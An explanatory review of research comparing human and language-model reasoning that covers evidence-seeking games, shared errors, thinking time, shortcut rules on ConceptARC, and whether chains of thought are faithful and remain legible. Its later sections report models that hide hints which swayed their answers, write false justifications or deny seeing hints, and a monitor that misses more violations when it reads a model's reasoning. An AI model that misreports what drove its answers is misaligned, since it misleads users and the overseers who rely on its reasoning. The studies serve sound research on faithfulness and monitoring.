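(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375

A second red from A raises this to 52%, while a green would cut it to 11%.

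This let the researchers measure the two skills separately. For each player, they calculated how often the player would have won by pressing the same buttons and then making a perfect final choice. They compared that with the win rate of a program trained to press buttons almost optimally. If a player wins 50% of games but would have won 60% with perfect final choices, and the program wins 70%, the player has lost 10 percentage points by drawing poor conclusions and another 10 by pressing the wrong buttons.

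People named the right button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The top quarter of participants did about 7% better. When models reasoned at greater length, they drew much better conclusions, and the strongest reasoning models matched or beat people at this. But their choice of buttons improved only slightly, with the best models coming close to the lower three-quarters of participants and staying well behind the top quarter.

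Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a simple mathematical description to each player's choices. It gives every button a running score, h, and updates it after each round:

hₜ = (1 − β)hₜ₋₁ + Δhₜ

Here Δhₜ is the new evidence and β describes the player's memory. When β is zero, the player gives early and late evidence equal weight. A positive β means the player gives more weight to late evidence, and a negative β means more weight to early evidence. In one game, the evidence pointed to button C at first and later to A. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, kept favouring C when it reasoned briefly but switched to A when it reasoned at length. Across models, longer reasoning usually moved β towards zero and made the final choice follow the evidence more closely, as skilled human players' choices do.

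The models still differed from people in how they chose what to find out next. Earlier results influenced the models' button presses much less than they influenced people's. This could matter in a task like diagnosis, where a doctor has to choose tests as well as interpret the results. The comparison was not quite equal, because people used a graphical version that stopped them from pressing unavailable buttons, while models could waste a turn by naming one.

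### Training a model on human choices

If models differ from people, developers could train them on what people do. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, which they described in *Nature* in 2025 as a model to predict and capture human cognition. They further trained one of Meta's Llama models on human choices from a large collection of psychology experiments.

A model can predict people's choices without capturing how they think, as the two kidney rules showed. A model trained on many different experiments has to fit far more evidence than one fitted to a single hospital's records, which rules out many wrong accounts of how people decide. But training rewards any correct prediction of the next choice, even if it relies on patterns that have nothing to do with how people made their choices.

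The button game offers a small test of training on this kind of human data, because Guiomar and colleagues included Llama models trained on it. Frontier models that reasoned at length were closer to people than the Llama models, which did not write out any reasoning. So the training had not given the Llama models a human way of weighing evidence that carried over to this game. But this is only one game, and the two groups differed in more than their training. A model trained on human choices and also allowed to reason might have been closer to people than either group.

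### Shared mistakes

Errors can reveal more than correct answers, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) looked at errors in abduction, which means choosing the best explanation when the evidence is inconclusive. In one question, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. Participants had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance (the correct answer). Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 questions, and eight models answered all 160.

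People were right 79% of the time overall. They scored 82.5% on the questions that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answered correctly, but 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on those it got wrong. The pattern was the same for the models as a group. Human accuracy was 84.6% on questions that at least three-quarters of the models answered correctly and 48.7% on questions that at least three-quarters got wrong.

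Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning about the questions and had not just memorised the answers, though he cannot rule out that they had seen some of them in training. Ambiguous questions could also explain the shared errors. The collection's creators had used an older language model to select pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart. If people split almost evenly on a question, the official answer may be debatable, and a person and a model could both get it "wrong" without thinking alike.

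Logic problems avoid this difficulty because the correct answer is beyond dispute. They also produce a well-known human error. Many people accept the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know the conclusion is true. Almost everyone sees that the argument fails when it is about cats instead of roses, although its form is the same. Familiar content can also help people reason. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic finding that people often fail to apply an if-then rule stated in abstract terms but succeed when an equivalent rule concerns a familiar social situation, such as checking who is old enough to drink.

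Psychologists call these content effects. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show them too, and Arthur suggests that they may help explain why models and people find the same questions hard. But the effect could have a different source in a model. Models learn from text in which people mostly assert things they believe, so a believable conclusion may simply be a more probable piece of text. A person may instead have stopped checking the argument once the conclusion seemed right. The resulting mistake would be the same. (Whether a machine ought to share people's mistakes is a separate matter.)

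Models can also be more easily swayed than people by nudges. A nudge influences a decision by changing how the choice is presented, such as by preselecting one option, without changing the options themselves. According to *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, extra reasoning can make the strongest models about as resistant as people, whose own resistance is far from complete, but it is expensive. When an option was preselected, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium effort. A company that reduces reasoning to save money may therefore get a model whose choices are less like a person's.

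### Thinking time

People usually take longer over harder problems, and reasoning models write more. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought with people's response times on seven kinds of reasoning task. Longer chains of thought predicted longer response times, both across problems within a task and across tasks. Five other models gave similar results.

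Problems that take reasoning models more processing also tend to take people more time, but the correlations within a task are weaker than MIT News suggested when it reported that these are "the very same problems." According to Arthur, de Varda and colleagues found correlations of 0.43 for syllogisms, which are short logical arguments like the one about roses, and 0.27 for problems about relations between things. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.

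Arthur repeated the comparison with his 160 questions because a model could have learned to write more on logic problems whose form is known to be difficult, without searching harder for the answer. The form of an abduction question doesn't indicate how difficult it is. He also adjusted for the length of the questions, since longer ones take people longer to read. The correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, but the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 was too small to be reliable.

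The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, accounted for about 30% of the variation in human response times (the square of its correlation with them), and DeepSeek-V3 for about 4%. Human times are noisy, so no model could have reached 100%, and Arthur estimates that the best one captured 35% of the variation that a model could explain. The length of a model's chain of thought also varies between attempts, and averaging 25 attempts by GPT-OSS-20B raised its correlation with human times from 0.41 to 0.55.

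These results show some overlap in which problems people and models find hard, but they don't show that both solve them in the same way. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, summarises the published exchange. One critic objected that a correlation in behaviour cannot establish that the mechanisms are similar. Others found that giving models more reasoning effort barely changed their accuracy on five of six tasks, which raises the question of what the extra text was for. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is real and needs explaining, whatever procedure produces it. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) adds that changing a model's reasoning budget doesn't change how closely the length of its reasoning follows human response times.

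### When to give up

Wang reanalyzed data from de Varda and colleagues, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The main test used 400 visual puzzles on which people had made 4,091 attempts. As before, models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted roughly a quarter longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Some people seem to have given up early, since the quickest quarter of failed human attempts typically involved 16 changes to the puzzle grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models kept writing, and their failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful ones of similar length. Users could therefore be misled if they take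 a long chain of thought as a sign of careful work, as they might with a colleague.

People and models differed in a similar way on a set of 144 intuitive reasoning problems. The evidence was less clear on problems about relations because the direction of the models' result depended on how Wang did the comparison, and each model made only five to eight errors. Because the data contained only one attempt per model at each problem, Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle and could not check whether a particular model writes more when it is about to fail.

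### Comparing the steps

Newell and Simon compared their program's steps with those of students who thought aloud. Li, Kargupta and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science research, including breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from a goal, checking a step and judging one's own abilities. They had GPT-4.1 mark where each element appeared in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models.

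A direct comparison of people and models used 30 problems that needed no special knowledge. Ten were story problems with a clear answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were open-ended cases. People recruited online made 1,346 recordings of themselves thinking aloud, and each of 15 models solved every problem once. One problem described a close friend who was attentive in person but took a day or two to answer texts. A participant and a small model both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The participant reasoned from personal feelings in 285 words, while the model used 744 words and worked through the facts as an outside observer.

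Every element that people used also appeared in the models' reasoning. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models, perhaps partly because people don't say everything they think. The two clearly more common in people were awareness of the situation and of their own knowledge and limits.

People and models differed more when they were wrong. Each element was scored from 0 to 2 for how clearly it was present, adjusted for length. People's average score for logical coherence fell from 1.81 in correct attempts to 1.02 in incorrect ones, a difference of 0.79, compared with only 0.18 for models. People who were failing also tended to say they weren't good at this type of problem. When models failed, they checked individual steps 71% less than when they succeeded. A confused explanation from a person is a good reason to doubt the answer, but a model's reasoning can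 read just as smoothly when it is wrong.

People kept closer track of their goals and their own limits on open-ended problems than on problems with a clear answer. Models kept less track of both on open-ended problems, and they also checked their work less. Li and colleagues connect this with training, which often rewards models for solving problems whose answers a computer can verify.

People and models reasoned more alike when they succeeded. In those cases, both tended to start by picking out the important features of a problem, except on story problems, where they started by working forward from the facts. Overall, though, models usually started building a solution straight away. When Li and colleagues gave models instructions based on successful patterns, such as identifying the competing positions in a dilemma before proposing ways to resolve it, the five strongest models improved by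 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems. The five weakest got slightly worse on average across all problems.

This suggests that strong models can reason in a more organised way than they usually do. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. Open-ended problems have no official answer, so the graders compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also turned the patterns into written instructions. Some of the improvement could have come from the models' answers becoming more like Claude's.

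All these comparisons concern what people said and what models wrote, and neither is a complete record of how they reached their answers.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct answer can rest on a rule that nobody intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures, while models usually received them as numbers, one for each colour.

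In one puzzle, where numbers stand for colours, the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the numbers that appear least often, sorting them, and taking the second smallest. This rule matched the examples and gave the correct answer, but it can fail when the colours are reordered. For example, if the row is 3, 5, 8, each number appears once and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. If the order is 8, 3, 5, the rule still gives 5, but the middle colour is now 3. A person who had understood "middle" would get both rows right.

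Beger and colleagues asked the models to state their rules, then compared these rules, and rules people had written in an earlier study, with the intended ones. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it could use programming tools, against 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. That share was also about 27% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people. The models' rules were more likely than people's to mention cells, rows and numbers, and less likely to mention objects and shapes.

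When the models saw pictures instead of numbers, their scores fell sharply, but they often understood more than the scores reflected. With programming tools, o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the puzzles and stated the intended rule for 40%. It had trouble reading the pictures and applying its own rule. Counting only correct grids would have overstated how human-like o3's reasoning was with numbers and understated it with pictures.

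The difference between people and models may be smaller than these figures suggest. When people answered correctly, the team could not classify about 19% of the rules they gave. People also never saw the numbers, so they couldn't have used Claude's shortcut, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts if they saw them. A model may not have used the rule it states, although the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. The same model could also give a different kind of rule on another try. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, the rule's classification stayed the same for just over half of the puzzles they could compare.

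### How people and machines generalise

Generalising means applying what one has learned to new cases. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning generalization between humans and machines* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*) that researchers use the term in different ways. In cognitive science, it usually involves forming an abstract idea or learning a concept. For example, a child who has learned what "middle" means can find the middle colour in a row or the middle child in a family.

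In machine learning, generalisation often means performing well on data from outside the training domain. Symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, generalises by applying a rule to every case that meets its conditions. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbols and tries to form abstractions, so of the three, its aim is closest to how people generalise.

Ilievski and colleagues compare these approaches on what people mean by generalisation, the methods that produce it and the ways of testing it. Their distinctions help explain why a high score on new puzzles can be misleading. A model that does well on cases it hasn't seen generalises by one common definition in machine learning, but it may not have grasped the concept a person would use, since the new puzzles may contain the same accidental patterns as the old ones.

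A tester could check for this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as which number stands for which colour. This wouldn't affect someone looking for the middle of a row, but Claude's rule depends on the order of the numbers and might stop working. In early experiments on two better-known sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, Beger and colleagues found signs that models were fitted too closely to the standard numbering.

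Ilievski and colleagues write about people and AI working in teams, where this difference matters in practice. Someone who has seen a colleague handle ten cases well expects them to handle similar cases well, and uses human concepts to judge which cases are similar. If a model has learned different concepts, it may fail on a case that looks routine to the person relying on it.

### How old the evidence is

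The table shows what each study compared and the most recent or prominent models it tested.

| Study | Level | Main finding | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiomar and colleagues | Answers, and the process inferred from them | Longer reasoning brings conclusions close to people's, but models still choose evidence less well than skilled players | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Arthur | Errors and effort | People and models fail similar questions, and time and length are weakly to moderately correlated | Kimi-K2 Thinking, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 |
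| De Varda and colleagues | Effort | Problems that take people longer tend to draw longer reasoning from models | DeepSeek-R1 and five others |
| Wang | Effort | On visual puzzles, people's successful attempts last longer, while models' failed ones do | GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Li and colleagues | Steps | Models use the same elements as people but monitor themselves less on open-ended problems | Olmo 3, Qwen3 |
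| Beger and colleagues | Generalising | Models' correct answers rest on unintended or wrong rules more often than people's | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Results about the accuracy of models' answers can go out of date especially fast. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on ConceptARC, but by 2025 o3 scored slightly above people when it received the puzzles as numbers. Its rules still differed from people's, so a higher score in a newer model would not by itself show that this difference had gone.

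Studies of effort and steps are also harder to do on many commercial models. Wang could include only models that reveal their reasoning, and all six had weights that anyone can download. If a company shows users only a summary of its model's reasoning, or none of it, outside researchers can still count the model's correct answers, but they can't compare its full written reasoning with a person's.

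## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Even when a company shows a model's full reasoning, it can mislead a doctor who reads it to judge a diagnosis if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If a patient's guess that she has flu swayed the model, but the reasoning includes only her symptoms, the doctor will think the symptoms point to flu more strongly than they do.

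Many researchers trust the written reasoning anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that about a quarter also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 38%.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint that might sway the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again, but add a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, although models sometimes switch by chance. The researchers then read the chain of thought. They count it as faithful if it cites the professor's opinion and unfaithful if it argues for C without mentioning the professor. They ignore cases where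 the model doesn't switch to C, because the hint had no visible effect.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the models saw several solved examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, then a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position but never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks.

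Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues, used six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

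The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, and often wrote false justifications instead. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a 2026 paper, describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing hints that had demonstrably affected their answers.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader might therefore be warned when a hint misleads the model, but still overestimate how much the model worked out for itself.

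### Newer models

Young used Anthropic's six kinds of hint to test 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 or early 2026. The 498 questions covered school and university subjects as well as graduate-level science. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

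These rates depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three automatic classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that appealed to someone's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with one another barely more often than by chance. Small differences between models, or between studies of the same model, may therefore mean little.

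Users who see only a model's final answer may learn much less about what influenced it. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognised the hints' influence and then suppressed mention of it. The keyword search is weak evidence for this, because a model can mention a hint without saying that it mattered, and a short answer has less room to mention it. Young tested no closed models, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

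A convincing chain of thought may also mislead another AI. The magazine Exame (2026) reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a monitor missed 19% of violations when it was given only a model's actions, but 51% when it was also given the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's account of the test gives no reason for the difference.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers use hint tests to infer what influenced a model from changes in its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, while it added 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how the features affected one another between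 the question and the answer.

The model used two paths at the same time:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model combined a rough estimate of 92 with the memorized fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. This gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. People memorize that fact too, but the method they learn at school then carries the 1 into the tens column, which the model's rough estimate doesn't do.

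When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had used the school method, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced its answer in that conversation too and found the same features active as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing sums, so its explanation may describe how people add rather than how the model does.

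An experiment with a journal citation supports the account of the last-digit path. The journal *Polymer* published its 36th volume in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the model predicted the year in a citation to that volume, it used the same feature for adding 6 and 9. The researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

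Other researchers have found more methods of addition that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and they propose that the models add by rotating along this spiral. The AI company Goodfire describes a model that adds by solving several smaller problems at once. For 6 + 8, the model works out that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10, then combines clues like these to get 14.

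Claude gave its account of carrying the 1 after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, it could have used the written digits to reach the answer, and the text might have been accurate. Lindsey and colleagues found both accurate and misleading chains of thought in the same model. In an accurate one, for a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and its internal features showed that it was.

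The model was less reliable when it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate. In one version of the problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (With the angle in radians, it is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning led to the new answer. In the square-root problem, changing the suggested answer did not affect the result.

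These examples show that a model can write a false account of its reasoning, but they don't show how often this happens. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Steps from the wrong maze

If a model can misdescribe its reasoning, its written steps may help it for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this by training small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Most of the models learned from examples that included the steps of A*, a standard search program. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest value of

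f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell four moves from the start, with the goal three columns across and two rows up, has a value of 4 + 5 = 9. The steps follow a fixed format, so a program can check each one, which is rarely possible with ordinary prose.

The researchers then shuffled the steps between mazes. Each maze kept its correct solution, but the steps before it now came from a search of a different maze. These are the results for models trained and tested on one type of maze:

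| Training examples | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with valid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | No steps written |
| Correct steps and solutions | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Steps from other mazes and correct solutions | 83.3% | 0% |

On mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained on mismatched steps solved 89.1%, while the one trained on correct steps solved 56.2%. The researchers then trained the correct-steps model further, rewarding correct solutions. Afterwards it also solved 89.1% of these mazes, but the share of its correct solutions with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This measure is strict, since a single mistake makes the whole series of steps invalid, but the result shows that a model can get better at a task while its written reasoning gets worse.

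Writing steps clearly helped, since the model trained only on solutions did badly, but the steps did not have to be about the maze being solved. As the researchers mismatched steps and mazes in a larger share of the training examples, accuracy first fell and then recovered. They suggest that it matters more for the steps to be consistent than correct. It is still unclear how irrelevant steps help a model find a path.

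The results don't show that the reasoning of large models is meaningless, because Valmeekam's team trained some of its models to write irrelevant steps, while large models learn mostly from text in which the steps relate to the conclusion. They also don't show that the model trained on correct steps ignored them, because two models may solve the same maze in different ways. The way to find out whether a model relies on its steps is to change one and see whether the solution changes.

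Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results with Qwen3 8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, though they caution that its unknown training data makes the results harder to interpret. They conclude only that written steps need not have a meaning people can interpret. In safety-critical work, they would rather have an independent system check a model's solutions than rely on its written reasoning.

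### An omission or a false account?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network combines many influences at once, so any readable summary has to leave some out. A chain of thought could therefore omit a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and still describe reasoning that helped produce the answer.

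To test this, they used three small models that failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. In one test of the same chains of thought, they replaced the text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In another, they made the model unlearn a particular written step, then checked its answer again. By this second test, at least half of the chains of thought they could assess from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, contained a step that affected the answer.

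They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the text. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The "old text" is the reasoning it wrote without the hint, and the "new text" is what it wrote with the hint:

direct effect = p(hint, old text) − p(no hint, old text)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, old text)

Suppose p is 10% with no hint and the old text. Adding the hint but keeping the old text raises p to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Omitting the hint but using the new text raises p to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. In the real experiment, the professor hint had a reliable indirect effect on all three models, even though the texts did not acknowledge the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying a choice the model had already made.

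Written reasoning can affect a model's answer and still mislead the reader. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is C. This might lead the model to invent an argument for C, and that argument might then make the model more likely to answer C. Someone reading the argument would not know that the model would have argued for B without the professor's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that a model may mention the hint if it gets more chances. They generated many chains of thought for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k would mention it:

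1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that followed the hint, c is how many of those mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If two out of ten attempts mention the hint, the probability of finding at least one mention is 20% with one attempt and 67% with four. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. The models rarely mentioned hints in metadata or visual marks, however many attempts they had.

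This is weaker evidence that the omissions are harmless. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts at each question would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but most users read only one. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions in Anthropic's study either, because chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge was also unreliable at detecting acknowledgements, though the first two tests gave the same results when limited to texts that contained none of the hint's words.

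Part of the disagreement is about what faithfulness requires. Barez and colleagues want an explanation to disclose all the relevant causes of a conclusion, though they don't expect it to match every internal operation. How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing where the idea came from, but a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion needs to know whether the model is only repeating the first opinion.

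### Reasoning the model needs

A model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, so hint tests may be weak evidence about hard tasks, where the model needs its written steps and those steps may be more faithful. Korbak and colleagues add that when an ordinary model reasons only because it is prompted to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output, whereas reasoning models learn to use the text to work out answers.

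Researchers can test whether a model relies on a step in its written reasoning by changing that step. For example, if a model calculates 17 × 24 as 340 + 68, they could replace 340 with 350. If the model relies on the written number, it should answer 418 instead of 408. Lanham and colleagues made changes of this kind to Claude models' reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

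Even reasoning with several steps may leave out important work. Barez and colleagues report that models sometimes write down a mistake and then correct it without comment. For example, a model might write that the long side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct length, 13 cm, to work out the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer. The maze experiment is another reason for caution, because those models did much better when they wrote steps, even steps that described a different maze.

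### People misreport their reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested also favoured an option because of its position and gave other reasons for choosing it.

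Like Korteling and colleagues, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's explanations are often plausible guesses. A guess is right if the plausible cause is also the real one. Anthropic's explanation of the addition result is similar, since the model described the method people usually give for such a sum.

A model's unreliable explanation is no more useful to a doctor just because a colleague might also have given one. The fact that people also give unreliable explanations is a reason to expect less of explanations from either source, and to test them where possible. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination can send out matching job applications under different names and compare the replies, instead of relying on the reasons employers give. A hint test works in much the same way, and it is easier to run because a model can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering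 its earlier answers.

We can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence about a model's reasons than about a person's. The stakes can also be higher, because thousands of hospitals might use the same model, and an unreported influence on its decisions could affect patients in all of them. In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, more than half of participants said that truthful explanations of an AI's decision process were essential or very desirable for self-driving cars and kidney allocation. A fluent chain of thought does not meet that demand unless developers have tested whether its stated reasons affected the decision and whether it leaves out others that did.

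## Whether reasoning stays readable as models are trained for performance

Developers can test whether a model's stated reasons affected its decision only if people can follow those reasons. Language models start out with readable reasoning because they learn from text that people wrote, but their later training mostly rewards right answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new flagship model, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's chain of thought. Critics had already blamed the model's design, while OpenAI's chief scientist said the trend had other causes.

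### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning, and four reach the right answer. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. A common method gives each attempt credit equal to its score minus the average score, so the correct attempts get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the wrong ones get −0.5. Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. If two of the correct attempts are in plain English and two are in jumbled abbreviations, all four get the same credit.

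This gives the model no reason to write either clearly or badly. If both styles succeed equally often, the style may drift by chance. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists such drift among the ways that reinforcement learning could make reasoning harder to monitor. Limiting length is another. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, and developers subtract 0.0005 points for each token to save money. A correct 400-token solution then earns 0.80 points and a 150-token one earns 0.925, so the model learns to leave out any step it can do without, even if a reader needs it. A model might also learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers, even though nobody scores the reasoning itself.

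OpenAI also had reasons to expect reasoning to stay readable. Developers don't penalise the model for what it writes in its chain of thought, and training favours text that helps it reach the answer. But such text need not help a reader, as the mismatched maze steps showed. The method is also new. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that results first convinced him and his colleagues in mid-2023 that they could scale up the training of reasoning models.

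Some reasoning has already become unreadable, as Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Jose used an AI judge to look for text with no discernible meaning. This method can find gibberish, but it may miss a chain of thought that omits an essential step even though every sentence makes sense. A capable judge may also follow reasoning that a person or a less capable model could not.

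### Handing over part of a solution

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested legibility by giving weaker models parts of a strong model's reasoning. For example, if a strong model working out 17 × 24 first writes that 17 × 20 is 340, a weak model that reads this step has less left to do, whereas one that reads only "408" gets the answer but no help with the working.

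Their measure, transfer utility, came from four stages:

1. Twelve reasoning models wrote solutions to 5,000 competition maths problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests. This produced 84,396 reasoning traces, the researchers' name for written chains of thought.
2. To compare like with like, the researchers measured transfer only on problems that all the strong models had answered correctly.
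3. They split each trace into sentences and gave growing portions of it to two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The small models could write up to 1,024 more tokens to finish the problem.
4. They recorded how often the small models were right at each point in the trace, then averaged these figures.

In symbols, if μ(x) is the small models' accuracy after reading the first x% of a trace, and there are N points along the trace, then

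transfer utility = (1/N) × Σ μ(x)

Suppose accuracy is measured at four points in a reasoning trace: 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through. If accuracy at these points is 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, transfer utility is 60%. If another trace gives 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%, its transfer utility is only 32.5%. Both traces reveal the answer by the end, but the first is useful much earlier.

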